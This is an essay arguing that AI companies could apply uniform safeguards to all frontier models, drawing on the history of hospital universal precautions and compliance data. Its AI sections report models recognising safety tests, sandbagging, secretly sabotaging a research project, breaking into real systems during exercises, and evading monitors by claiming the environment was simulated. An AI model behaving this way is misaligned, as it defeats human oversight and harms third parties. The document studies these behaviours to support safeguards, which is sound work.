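# Treating every frontier AI model as possibly misaligned: what universal precautions in hospitals suggest about whether AI companies could keep it up

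## Universal precautions in hospitals and the equivalent rule for AI models

Under universal precautions, hospital staff handle every patient's blood, and certain other body fluids, as if they were infectious. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, recommended this rule in August 1987, during the AIDS epidemic. It was meant to protect staff from the human immunodeficiency virus (HIV, which causes AIDS), hepatitis B (a viral infection of the liver), and other infections carried in blood. In 1996 CDC replaced it with a broader rule, standard precautions, which is still the minimum it recommends for every patient. An AI company could adopt a similar rule and apply the same safeguards to all its models without first working out which are dangerous. It is harder to say whether the company could keep this up year after year, and hospitals have close to four decades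 of experience with the original rule.

Universal precautions and the equivalent rule for AI models are blanket rules, which apply the same precaution to every case without sorting the cases first. Hospitals began with the alternative, risk-stratified screening, in which someone tests or sorts the cases and keeps the stronger precautions for those that look risky.

### Patients who looked well

CDC's first isolation manual had seven categories of precaution, including one for blood, each with its own coloured card. Staff had nothing to decide once they had the card, but some patients were isolated more than their infections required, according to CDC's *History of Guidelines for Isolation Precautions in Hospitals* (2007). A 1983 guideline extended the blood category to other body fluids. The category still applied only to patients with a known or suspected bloodborne infection, according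 to CDC's 1988 update, *Universal Precautions for Prevention of Transmission of Human Immunodeficiency Virus*.

That system depends on knowing whom to suspect. People can carry HIV or hepatitis B for years while looking and feeling well. CDC's *Recommendations for Prevention of HIV Transmission in Health-Care Settings* (1987) argued for a new rule because neither a medical history nor an examination could reliably identify every infected patient. CDC estimated that the standard HIV blood test detected at least 99 percent of people who had been infected for twelve weeks or more. But the test looks for antibodies, which the body usually takes six to twelve weeks to produce, so a recently infected patient could test negative. In an emergency department, the result might also arrive after staff had already been exposed to the patient's blood.

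Kelen, Fritz and colleagues (1988), in *Unrecognized Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection in Emergency Department Patients*, tested blood from 2,302 consecutive adult patients at an inner-city emergency department and found HIV in 119 of them, or 5.2 percent. Only 27 had come in with a known, symptomatic infection. The other 92, or 77 percent of those infected, had infections that nobody had recognised. They made up 4.0 percent of the 2,275 patients who came in without a known, symptomatic infection.

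If staff had worn gloves only for patients with a known risk factor, such as injecting drugs, they would have gone without them for more than half of the infected patients. The clinical team established whether risk factors were present for only 29 percent of patients. Infection was more common among the 276 patients with an identified risk factor (13.0 percent) than among the 1,616 whose status was unknown (3.1 percent), but the unknown group was so much larger that it included more infected people, about 50 against about 36.

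However, none of the 102 patients who reported having no risk factors was infected, which suggests that a proper history, where staff could get one, sorted patients by risk fairly well. But with only 102 patients, the true infection rate in this group could still be as high as about 3 percent, and staff had no such history for most patients. Kelen and colleagues concluded that their data supported universal precautions, but noted that the data came from a single department.

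Other counts from the period are similar. *Unsuspected human immunodeficiency virus in critically ill emergency patients* (1987), an earlier and smaller study, found 6 positives among 203 patients with no history of HIV. *Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection in Emergency Department Patients*, by Kelen, DiGiovanna and colleagues, found 152 infected patients among 2,544 at the Johns Hopkins Hospital. *Estimation of the Prevalence of Undiagnosed and Diagnosed HIV* collects older emergency-department studies, in which the undiagnosed share of HIV infections fell from between 49 and 77 percent in 1987–1990 to between 20 and 28 percent by the mid-1990s. The original argument for the blanket rule therefore weakened within a decade, at least for HIV, but hospitals kept the rule.

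Any one accident carried a small risk of HIV infection for the worker. In CDC's surveillance project, 351 workers who had cut or pricked themselves in accidents involving HIV-infected blood gave blood samples both at the time and later. Three of them (0.9 percent) became infected. None of the 74 workers with only a splash to the skin or eyes did. Staff would have to take the precaution every time to prevent a harm that few of them would ever see.

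### From advice to legal duty

In 1987, CDC recommended that hospital staff take the same blood precautions with every patient. Staff should wear gloves to draw blood or to touch any patient's blood, body fluids, broken skin or mucous membranes. They should add a mask and eye protection for procedures likely to produce droplets, and a gown where they expect splashes. They should put used needles straight into a puncture-resistant container, without recapping them. CDC also dropped the separate isolation category for known carriers and the warning labels on blood samples, which were unnecessary once staff treated all blood alike. It recommended that employers train their workers, supply the equipment, monitor whether workers followed the rule, and retrain or, if necessary, discipline those who did not.

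Under CDC's 1988 update, universal precautions covered blood, semen, vaginal secretions, and the fluids around the brain, joints, lungs, heart, abdominal organs and fetus. They did not cover faeces, urine, vomit, sputum, sweat or tears, unless these contained visible blood. CDC left the choice of barrier to judgment, because nobody could specify the right one for every clinical situation. It also acknowledged an exception for a low-risk population. Some volunteer blood-donation centres, where infection was known to be very rare, had relaxed the advice that skilled staff wear gloves to draw blood. CDC's condition was that the centres reconsider the policy periodically and keep gloves available for anyone who wanted them.

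Some hospitals went further than CDC, with a system called body substance isolation. It covered all moist body substances from all patients, whatever their presumed infection status, and relied mainly on gloves. Staff no longer had to tell one fluid from another. CDC later noted that the system was weak against infections that spread by large droplets or from dry surfaces, included little on ventilation for airborne diseases, and did not call for handwashing after glove removal unless the hands were visibly soiled.

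All of this was advice until the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, published its *Final Rule on Occupational Exposure to Bloodborne Pathogens* on 6 December 1991. The rule took effect on 6 March 1992. OSHA had estimated that bloodborne infections caught at work caused more than 200 deaths a year, according to the University System of Georgia's *The Bloodborne Pathogen Standard*. The rule was meant for about 5.6 million workers, according to an official question-and-answer document reproduced by ILPI, a safety-information publisher.

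The legal text, OSHA's *Bloodborne pathogens*, places the duty on the employer. Any employer whose staff may come into contact with blood must write an exposure control plan, list the jobs and tasks that involve such contact, and review the plan at least once a year. The employer must also provide protective equipment free of charge. Workers must wear gloves whenever they can reasonably expect hand contact with blood, though the standard keeps the exception for volunteer blood-donation centres, with conditions. In "rare and extraordinary circumstances", a worker may briefly go without protection if, in their professional judgment, it would have prevented care or made the situation more dangerous. The employer must then investigate and document what happened.

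The OSHA standard also requires employers to start with safer ways of doing the work and with engineering controls, which are devices that isolate or remove the hazard, such as sharps containers and self-sheathing needles. Gloves and gowns are for whatever exposure remains. Congress strengthened these requirements with the Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act of 2000, after which OSHA required safer needle devices and a log of injuries from contaminated needles.

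### Standard precautions and the tiers above them

By the mid-1990s, hospitals were using parts of several systems under several names. Walter Hierholzer, who chaired the CDC committee on hospital infection control, gave this confusion as the reason for starting over, according to *Standard in, universal out in final CDC isolation rule*, a Relias Media news report on the 1996 guideline. The committee merged universal precautions with body substance isolation and called the result standard precautions.

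The new system has two tiers. The lower tier, standard precautions, applies to every patient and protects patients as well as staff. It covers urine, faeces, vomit and the other fluids that the 1987 rule had left out. According to *CDC standard precautions for infection control* (1996), staff need to wash their hands after contact with any of these, even if they wore gloves. The upper tier is for patients with particular infections, known or suspected, and depends on how the infection spreads: airborne precautions for measles, droplet precautions for whooping cough, and contact precautions for bacteria that resist several drugs. Staff need not wait for a laboratory to confirm the diagnosis, because the guideline lists sets of symptoms that justify the extra measures.

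The committee adopted all this on fairly thin evidence. It graded every one of the standard precautions "1B", meaning that experts strongly recommended them on a good rationale and suggestive data, without definitive studies. Hierholzer told Relias Media that most of the measures "cannot be studied either for ethical or statistical reasons". In 2007 CDC cited successful experience with the approach and reaffirmed it as the foundation of infection control in all healthcare settings. OSHA's legal standard still uses the 1987 term "universal precautions", although OSHA's *Worker protections against occupational exposure to infectious diseases* acknowledges that specialists no longer use universal precautions on their own. OSHA's *Healthcare Wide Hazards* lists both body substance isolation and standard precautions as acceptable alternatives.

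Under universal precautions, the task triggers the precaution, which matters for anyone who wants to borrow the rule. A nurse puts on gloves because a task involves blood, and does not have to form any view of the patient. The nurse still uses plenty of judgment about the work, such as whether a procedure will splash.

The blanket rule was also never enough on its own. Even in 1987, CDC kept separate isolation for tuberculosis and infectious diarrhoea, and since 1996 its guidance has explicitly set a minimum level of precautions for every patient, with risk tiers above it. Hospitals still sort patients by risk, but they no longer let a reassuring test result take anyone below that minimum.

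### The equivalent rule for AI

The AI version concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many now work as agents, which browse the web, retrieve information and take actions for a user. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer and users did not intend. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) quotes a narrower definition, which covers only a model's objectives. The means matter because a model with a legitimate task can still do damage while carrying it out, for instance by deleting files that are in its way.

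Much of the risk arises inside the companies, through internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own models for its own work, often before release. A new model may write the company's code or run its experiments months before any customer sees it. The company's own staff are then best placed to notice a problem, and the company decides which safeguards to put in place. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported a warning from two AI research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, that in many cases companies had not deployed internal safeguards at all.

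A misaligned model may show no sign of it, much as a carrier of hepatitis B may have no symptoms. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) was about 90 percent confident that current models do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. RohanS also believed, less confidently, that misalignment could still carry a better than 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe, because of bad behaviour on the tiny remainder. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying in the same discussion, accepted most of this but not the last step. These are personal estimates, and nobody has measured the quantities involved. If the first claim is even roughly right, a company can learn little about the rare cases from weeks of good behaviour in ordinary use.

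Formal tests have a weakness too. The *AI safety* page of AIAIAI.FYI, a news aggregator, carries a report from The Decoder that OpenAI finds its newer models increasingly able to detect safety tests and adapt their answers. This account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, a misaligned model could pass a safety test, much as a recently infected patient can test negative.

Under the equivalent rule for AI models, *untrusted by default*, a company applies the same minimum safeguards for a given kind of action to every frontier model it runs, whether or not tests have found that model misaligned. The company can add safeguards after a bad test result, but it never lowers the minimum after a clean one.

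Despite what its name may suggest, the rule assumes only that some models may be misaligned and that the company cannot reliably tell which. A company can follow it and still think that its own model is very probably fine. In the emergency department that Kelen and colleagues studied, about 95 percent of patients did not have HIV, and a nurse who wore gloves for all of them was not suggesting that any particular patient was infected.

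Companies can follow the rule and still use the models. Hospital staff wear gloves so that they can treat patients, and in 1987 the CDC insisted that hospitals that tested for HIV must not deny care to patients who tested positive. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox* similarly recommends building systems on the assumption that no AI agent is perfectly aligned, restricting the data each agent can reach, and then using the agents.

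Misuse by people is a separate problem from misalignment. When someone asks a model for help with a weapon, the bad intentions are theirs, and a model that refuses may be working as its developer intended. Outsiders can also plant instructions in a web page or document to make an agent do something its user never asked for. This is called prompt injection, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) likens it to social engineering. Some defences against misuse also help against misalignment. O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* argues for systems that stay safe even when an attacker fools the model, and the access limits this implies would also contain a misaligned model. Other defences may conflict with preventing misalignment. simeon_c's *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (2026) argues that training a model to refuse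 misuse under every kind of pressure can itself produce misaligned behaviour. The argument rests on one incident and a guess about the mechanism, but it is still a reason not to take a company's work against misuse as evidence that it is guarding against misalignment.

No AI company or hospital epidemiologist seems to have proposed universal precautions as a model for AI in print. The nearest thing is a family of arguments for planning around failure. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, for example, compares safeguards to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter, and gives top priority to measures that would let a company correct course after building or deploying a misaligned model. The hospital comparison is best treated as a test of whether such a policy could last, with these counterparts:

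| In a hospital | In an AI company |
|---|---|
| A patient | A frontier model |
| Contact with blood or another covered fluid | An action that could do damage, such as running code on company systems |
| Gloves, eye protection, sharps containers | Access limits, activity records, review, human approval |
| A blood test for HIV or hepatitis B | An alignment test, which looks for signs that a model is misaligned |
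| Extra isolation for measles or tuberculosis | Extra safeguards for a model that tests have flagged |

The analogy is inexact in some ways. In particular, a company may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same fault, while each hospital patient is a separate case.

The third row also mixes two kinds of protection, as the OSHA standard does. A limit on which files a model can open is like a sharps container, because once in place it works no matter who is on duty. Human approval is more like a glove, because a person has to supply it each time. Someone who receives hundreds of permission requests, nearly all of them harmless, may develop approval fatigue and stop reading them closely. A company therefore needs to know both coverage and compliance. Coverage is the share of its AI activity that a safeguard reaches, and compliance is the share of occasions calling for a precaution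 on which people take it. Compliance can be very low even when coverage is high.

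## When a blanket rule beats screening: the arithmetic

A company that tests its models for misalignment could reserve its strictest safeguards for the models that fail. Whether this protects better than applying them to every model depends on how many misaligned models the tests miss and how reliably staff follow precautions that apply in every case. The calculation is simple, but for AI the numbers are hard to find.

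### The risk left after a clean result

Suppose that a share p of all cases is risky. A test flags a share s of the risky cases, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, which is its false-positive rate. The cases that pass include the risky ones that the test missed, p(1 − s) of the total, and the harmless ones that it cleared, (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance that a case is risky although it passed is therefore:

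p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 1 percent of 100,000 patients are infected, and a blood test has a sensitivity of 99.5 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. The test misses 5 of the 1,000 infected patients and clears 98,505 of the 99,000 others. A patient who tests negative has a 5 in 98,510 chance of being infected, or about 0.005 percent.

Suppose 5 percent of 10,000 models are misaligned, and an alignment test catches 70 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Of the 500 misaligned models, 150 pass, along with 9,025 of the 9,500 others, so a model that passes still has about a 1.6 percent chance of being misaligned. A clean alignment test therefore cuts the risk only threefold, while a negative blood test cuts it about 200-fold. The inputs for the AI example are illustrative too, and nobody has measured p for frontier models.

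False alarms affect this result much less. If f were 20 percent instead of 5, the remaining risk would rise only from 1.6 to 1.9 percent. False alarms matter more when interpreting a failed test. In the example, the test flags 350 misaligned models and 475 sound ones, so more than half of the flagged models are sound.

The formula also holds only if results arrive before anyone needs them, which an emergency department could not count on. If staff have timely results for only half of their patients, even the 99.5 percent test finds only about half of the infections in time. The risk among unflagged patients is then about 0.5 percent, a hundred times higher than if every result had arrived in time. AI companies can have a similar gap, because they use models internally before they finish testing them. In an April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that all the severe incidents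 it had seen in which the model took excessive measures to finish a task involved earlier versions, which its staff had already used extensively.

### Adding compliance

Under risk-stratified screening, a risky contact gets the precaution only if the test flags the case and staff then comply. The protected share is s times compliance. Under a blanket rule the test plays no part, and the protected share is simply compliance. If the precaution works equally well either way, the blanket rule protects more risky contacts only when:

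compliance under the blanket rule > s × compliance under targeting

If compliance were the same under both, the blanket rule would protect more contacts than targeting with any imperfect test. The case for targeting is that people may take more care when they have been warned. Suppose staff comply 40 percent of the time under a blanket rule and 80 percent of the time with flagged cases. Out of 1,000 risky contacts, the blanket rule protects 400. Targeting protects 560 if the test's sensitivity is 70 percent and 400 if it is 50 percent, so at these compliance rates the blanket rule protects more only if sensitivity is below 50 percent.

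In the emergency department that Kelen and colleagues studied, 92 patients had HIV infections that nobody had recognised. A known risk factor would have identified about 36 of them, so the sensitivity, s, was 39 percent. If staff had worn gloves only for patients with a known risk factor, and had done so 80 percent of the time, they would have protected themselves in about 31 percent of contacts with these 92 patients. A blanket rule that they followed only 40 percent of the time would have done better. But if they had been able to screen with a blood test that had 99.5 percent sensitivity and instant results, the blanket rule would have needed almost 80 percent compliance to do as well. The hospitals' case for a blanket rule therefore depended heavily on not having such results in time.

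The variables p and f don't appear in the inequality, but they determine how much work each policy takes. In the alignment example, targeting applies the precaution to about 8 percent of models, while the blanket rule applies it to all of them, about twelve times as many. Whether the extra protection is worth the extra work depends on how burdensome the precaution is. The extra work may also lower compliance, as in approval fatigue.

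This affects some safeguards more than others. A limit on which files a model can open should get about the same compliance whether it covers one model or fifty, so the blanket rule does better. For human approval, targeting could easily do better. Targeting also does better if the company has a stronger response for flagged models, such as withdrawing them. If withdrawal always works, targeting protects a share equal to the test's sensitivity, s, so a blanket rule with 40 percent compliance does worse than targeting with any test whose sensitivity is above 40 percent.

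A company can also combine screening with a blanket rule, as hospitals do and as untrusted by default allows. If the test has a sensitivity of 70 percent, staff would protect 80 percent of the risky contacts it flags and 40 percent of the ones it misses, or 68 percent overall, compared with 56 percent under screening alone and 40 percent under the blanket rule alone. This holds only if routine precautions don't make staff respond less carefully to flagged models, and a clean result doesn't make them careless with the rest.

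### Why sensitivity is hard to know for AI

Measuring a test's sensitivity requires a set of cases already known to be risky. Doctors can run an HIV test on people with confirmed infections and count how many it detects. Nobody has a comparable set of frontier models that became misaligned by accident and were identified by a better method.

A model may also notice a test and behave differently, whereas a blood sample contains the same antibodies whether or not anyone tests it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest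 model scored highest.

This measures an ability, which a model may not use to behave better in tests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and others in which only five of twenty-five models had a gap in behaviour of more than 1 percent, and work by Knecht and others in which a model's stated awareness of being tested had little effect on what it did. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that go with recognising a test in Mythos Preview. This modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Anthropic said it had no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes the situation is real.

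Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. That would raise f instead of lowering s.

According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would be unreliable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) calls test recognition the biggest challenge in its alignment assessments. Anthropic still judged the risk adequately managed for its models at the time, partly because it also looks at records of real use, which involve no test for the model to recognise.

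Misalignment also differs from infection in that it can depend on the situation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put 12 models into a simulated research project that the model had reason to object to, and ran each model 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. But the researchers had developed the scenario by trial and error on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn that a low rate for another model may only mean they didn't find the version that would trigger sabotage in it. Even in this one scenario, a model with no sabotage in 20 runs could have a true rate as high as 16 percent.

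For this reason a test has no single sensitivity. Anthropic distinguishes models that are misaligned in most situations from models that are misaligned in only a few. It expects audits to be better at finding models that are misaligned in most situations, because an auditor has many more chances to come across the problem.

### Audits of deliberately misaligned models

Without natural cases, researchers make models misaligned on purpose and check whether auditors can find the problem. The February *Risk Report* describes four such exercises at Anthropic:

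| Models made misaligned | Auditor | Found | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude Haiku 3.5 model with a subtle fault | Human investigators | 1 of 1 | The only exercise in which Anthropic worked hard to make the fault difficult to discover |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, instructed to behave oddly in ten ways | Automated audit | 7 of 10 | One of the three misses was a model quietly holding back effort on research |
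| Four variants of Claude Sonnet 4 with subtle faults | Automated audit, then a brief manual review | 4 of 4 | The review also found milder problems in all four comparison models |
| Three variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that sabotage the company | A person with an automated auditor | 3 of 3 | Anthropic had not trained the models to hide it; the auditors did not flag two harmless models |

Anthropic concluded that its methods catch "at least the large majority" of the behaviours it studied, at least in weaker models. It said it had since improved the methods but had not fully retested them with its newest tools or on its most capable models, which are the models most likely to escape detection.

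These counts are too small to settle much. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent, even if the ten behaviours were a random sample of what might go wrong, which they were not. In the example with 40 and 80 percent compliance, targeting beats the blanket rule only when sensitivity is above 50 percent, so this result doesn't show which is better. The false-positive rate is just as uncertain. The auditors cleared both harmless models in the sabotage exercise, but the review of the Sonnet 4 variants raised concerns about every comparison model, which Anthropic attributed to how it had trained them.

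*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a larger exercise and reported lower detection rates. It built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit to it. An automated auditor questioned each model and then made ten guesses. One of the guesses was right 35.5 percent of the time when the auditor used only ordinary chat, and 58 percent of the time when it had the best tool. If compliance is 40 percent with a blanket rule and 80 percent with targeted precautions, the blanket rule would do better at the 35.5 percent detection rate, and targeting would do better at 58 percent.

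Results also varied widely around these averages. With ordinary chat, the auditor identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With the best tool, it succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but the tool helped much less on models that had learned from examples. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it had to name the behaviour, which is harder than raising an alarm. But every model had a behaviour to find, so the exercise couldn't measure false alarms.

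Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, did include harmless models. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged (hid an ability during a test) and three that did not, and trained some of them to be confusing. Another team had 160 hours of work to tell them apart. It classified one of the five correctly, missing a sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models. With 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly. The researchers say the sample is too small to estimate detection rates, and that accidental sandbagging might be easier to find than the kind they trained in.

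They had more success when they stopped trying to tell the models apart. Training a model on a single correct answer from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was a poor way to detect sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues still recommend that developers use such training to remove any possible sandbagging, which is in effect a small blanket rule. They caution that it may work less well on models that came to sandbag by themselves.

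By April 2026 Anthropic had run another exercise, and this time its audit missed the misaligned model. The model put bugs into code only under conditions the audit did not cover. Anthropic considered the miss consistent with its view that audits may not catch behaviour that is rare or absent in the situations they examine, but its routine monitoring did catch the model. A company that monitored only models that had failed an audit would not have been monitoring this one.

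Audits have also failed outside the laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises, and said that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It had never tested its models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. When it built such a test, Claude Mythos 5, the model from the worst incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs. Audits can therefore miss a fault that they would readily detect if their designers had thought to test for it.

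### Where the hospital comparison breaks down

A model may respond to a safeguard, whereas a virus in a patient's blood does not respond to a nurse's gloves. Different models also respond differently. Anthropic re-ran parts of the cybersecurity incidents with an automatic filter that blocks dangerous actions. After a block, Claude Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. There were few re-runs, but the difference means a company cannot assume that a safeguard will work as well on a misaligned model as it did on a well-behaved one.

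Training can also change the evidence a safeguard relies on. Anthropic's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. According to the April report, a technical error caused this reasoning to affect the scoring in 8 percent of Mythos Preview's training episodes. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the reasoning becomes less useful as evidence.

A bigger difference is that the copies of an AI model are either all misaligned or all not. Under the earlier assumptions, a hospital that treats 100,000 patients can expect to miss about five infections, each a separate danger. A company that relies on one model with a clean test result has about a 1.6 percent chance that every copy is misaligned and a 98.4 percent chance that none is. The average risk may look tolerable, but one wrong test result affects everything the model does. This strengthens the case for safeguards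 that do not depend on the test result.

Running many copies of a model also gives the company more chances to notice that it is misaligned. Suppose a monitor catches 40 percent of harmful acts, and copies of a misaligned model commit five in total. If the catches are independent, the monitor has a 0.6^5, or about 8 percent, chance of missing all five, and so about a 92 percent chance of catching at least one. The company can then withdraw or retrain every copy at once. A hospital gets no such benefit, because identifying one carrier does nothing to reduce the risk from the next patient.

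But the catches may not be independent. Suppose there is an even chance that the monitor cannot detect this model's kind of misbehaviour, and that otherwise it catches 80 percent of harmful acts. It still catches 40 percent on average, but the chance of catching at least one in five drops to about 50 percent. If it always catches some kinds of misbehaviour and never catches the rest, with the same 40 percent average, the chance stays at 40 percent however many acts there are.

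In its April report, Anthropic argued that a model that attempted serious harm would probably do so more than once, because its decisions at different opportunities are roughly independent. It calculated that even in the least favourable case, the chance that the model makes either no attempt or at least two approaches 63 percent. But more than half of that 63 percent is the chance of no attempt. By the same formula, only about 42 percent of models that make one attempt go on to make another. Anthropic thinks the real odds are better than this worst case. It also limits the argument to harms from which it could recover, because catching a later attempt does not undo the harm from earlier ones.

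The cybersecurity incidents provide some evidence that safeguards have blind spots. Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the records, and it flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which was the worst of them. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. The same monitor would have caught an incident involving an unreleased research model. The filter that blocks dangerous actions would have stopped most of Mythos 5's actions but only 7 percent of the research model's. Together, the two safeguards would have caught all three incidents that Anthropic examined in depth, which suggests that a company gains more from adding a safeguard with different weaknesses than from expanding the one it has.

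A model that gets past the tests may also be better than average at getting past the monitor. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that catastrophic harm from undetected, widespread misalignment was "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The newsletter writer thezvi disagreed in *Anthropic Risk Report*, arguing that misalignment which had escaped detection so far would probably escape mitigation too. The blanket rule's advantage in the inequality comes entirely from the cases that the test missed, so it shrinks if the precaution works less well on those cases. In the April exercise, monitoring did catch a model that the audit had missed, but that is only one counterexample. A limit on what a model can reach should suffer less from this problem than a monitor does, because it can stop a harmful act without having to recognise it.

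Finally, the harm may fall on outsiders. A nurse who skips gloves mainly endangers herself, and the 1987 rule relied partly on that self-interest. In the cybersecurity incidents, the victims were other companies that weren't involved in the tests and had no say in the safeguards. The inequality takes compliance as given, but people may comply less when somebody else bears the risk. Hospital figures for glove use may therefore overstate how well AI companies would comply. Handwashing may be a closer match because it protects the next patient more than the nurse.

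## Observation in hospitals: how far staff complied and whether injuries fell

Whether a blanket rule works better than screening depends largely on compliance, which hospital researchers began to measure soon after 1987. A rule like universal precautions can fail in three ways: hospitals may not really adopt it, staff may not follow it, and exposures to blood may not fall even if staff do follow it.

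For the doctoral thesis *New National Strategies for Hospital Infection Control* (1992), Birnbaum sent a questionnaire to Canada's 943 acute-care hospitals in 1989 and got 556 usable replies. About three quarters of the hospitals that gave usable replies said they had adopted a new system. Of those, 359 named universal precautions and 50 named body substance isolation, a broader system.

Birnbaum compared each hospital's claim with its actual policies. A hospital with universal precautions should have dropped its special warning labels for specimens, waste and linen, limited the rule to certain body fluids, and refused to let gloves replace handwashing. Only 20 of the 359 had done all three. This figure understates adoption, because only 43 percent had accepted the limit on fluids, and a hospital that ignored the limit was taking more precautions than the rule required.

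More worryingly, only 29 percent of the hospitals that claimed universal precautions had stopped putting warning labels on specimens, which Birnbaum thought might invite a double standard. Staff who see warnings on some tubes may take less care with the rest. In one study that Birnbaum cites, only 67 percent of specimens with HIV and 28 percent of those with hepatitis B had a label, so a missing label did not mean a specimen was safe. An AI company could make the same mistake by announcing that it trusts no model by default while its engineers keep an informal list of the ones they trust.

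### What observers counted

Infection-control staff at thirty-five of the hospitals then covertly watched intensive-care nurses do any of twelve listed tasks, such as changing a drip line or dressing a wound. Nurses wore gloves about 60 percent of the time, with hospitals ranging from 0 to 100 percent. The observers also looked through 320 full needle containers. In about a third of them, staff had recapped more than half of the needles, although national guidelines advised against it.

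The 60 percent could be too high for the whole country, because the hospitals were volunteers and half of the 72 that enrolled dropped out. Hospitals that dropped out or never enrolled may well have done worse. But the figure could also be too low, because Birnbaum expected gloves for every task on the list, including some that universal precautions did not normally cover, such as emptying a urine bag.

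Many of the other early studies come from emergency departments, where staff meet a lot of blood and often have little time to prepare. Baraff and Talan (1989), in *Compliance with universal precautions in a university hospital emergency department*, recorded what staff wore during treatment. Henry, Campbell and colleagues (1994), in *Compliance with universal precautions and needle handling and disposal practices*, had seven trained nurses watch two suburban emergency departments near Minneapolis for 400 hours in the summer of 1990 and record 1,822 procedures. Evanoff, Kim and colleagues (1999), in *Compliance With Universal Precautions Among Emergency Department Personnel Caring for Trauma Patients*, used video to count the precautions staff missed.

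| Study | Gloves | Eye protection | Mask | Gown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baraff and Talan, critical patients | 64 to 100%, depending on the task | 18% | 1% | 28% |
| Henry and colleagues | 67% | 51% | 16% | 15% |
| Evanoff and colleagues, trauma patients | 97% | 78% | 68% | 94% |

The rows measure slightly different things. Henry and colleagues counted only the procedures that called for each item, while Baraff and Talan reported the use of masks, gowns and eyewear as a share of all encounters with critical patients. The last row is 100 percent minus the failure rate that Evanoff and colleagues reported. They still called compliance poor, partly because they saw smaller lapses in 55.5 percent of 752 patient encounters. Attending surgeons, the most senior group, were the least likely to take precautions.

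Henry and colleagues also counted how often blood got on someone's hands, which was in 77 of 804 interactions with gloves and 37 of 759 without. Staff wore gloves in about half of the interactions, but those included about two thirds of the blood contacts, so staff were fairly good at guessing which tasks would be bloody. In the other third of contacts, the blood reached bare skin. Staff also wore gloves for 71 percent of procedures on men and 61 percent of procedures on women, although universal precautions were supposed to prevent glove use from varying with the patient.

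Compliance could improve quickly when a hospital enforced the precautions. Kelen, Fleetwood and DiGiovanna (1990) observed the Johns Hopkins emergency department around the clock in July 1989, a year after an earlier study that used the same method. Between the two studies, the hospital made the precautions compulsory, with repercussions for staff who ignored them, but left its training unchanged. Overall compliance rose from 44.0 to 74.4 percent. Among paramedics, who did not answer to the hospital, it rose only from 8 to 14 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

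The paramedics are a useful but imperfect comparison. Anything else that happened that year, such as growing fear of AIDS, should have affected them too, but they did different work and started from a much lower level. Under the new policy, compliance during major procedures rose from 17 percent to only 55 percent. Spot checks in the two months after the study found overall compliance holding at 73 percent, but two months is a short time for judging whether a rule can last.

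Training alone gave less consistent results. In *Effect of education on the use of universal precautions*, glove use with critical trauma patients rose from 66.7 to 87.7 percent after a training programme. Staff also wore gloves more often when drawing blood from other patients, and gowns more often during trauma care, but those two increases could have been due to chance.

The case for targeting assumes that staff take much more care once they know a patient is infected. Evidence from hospitals only weakly supports this. Birnbaum reports a decade of studies suggesting that, before universal precautions, fewer than half of staff followed their hospital's isolation rules even when warned that a patient was infected. Birnbaum also cites a study of trauma care by Hammond and colleagues, which found poor compliance even with patients known or suspected to have HIV. Hoffman's *Universal Precautions*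 summarises a 1997 study by Roup of 25 intensive-care nurses. Their overall compliance was 67 percent, and knowing or suspecting that a patient had an infection such as HIV or hepatitis made only a moderate difference.

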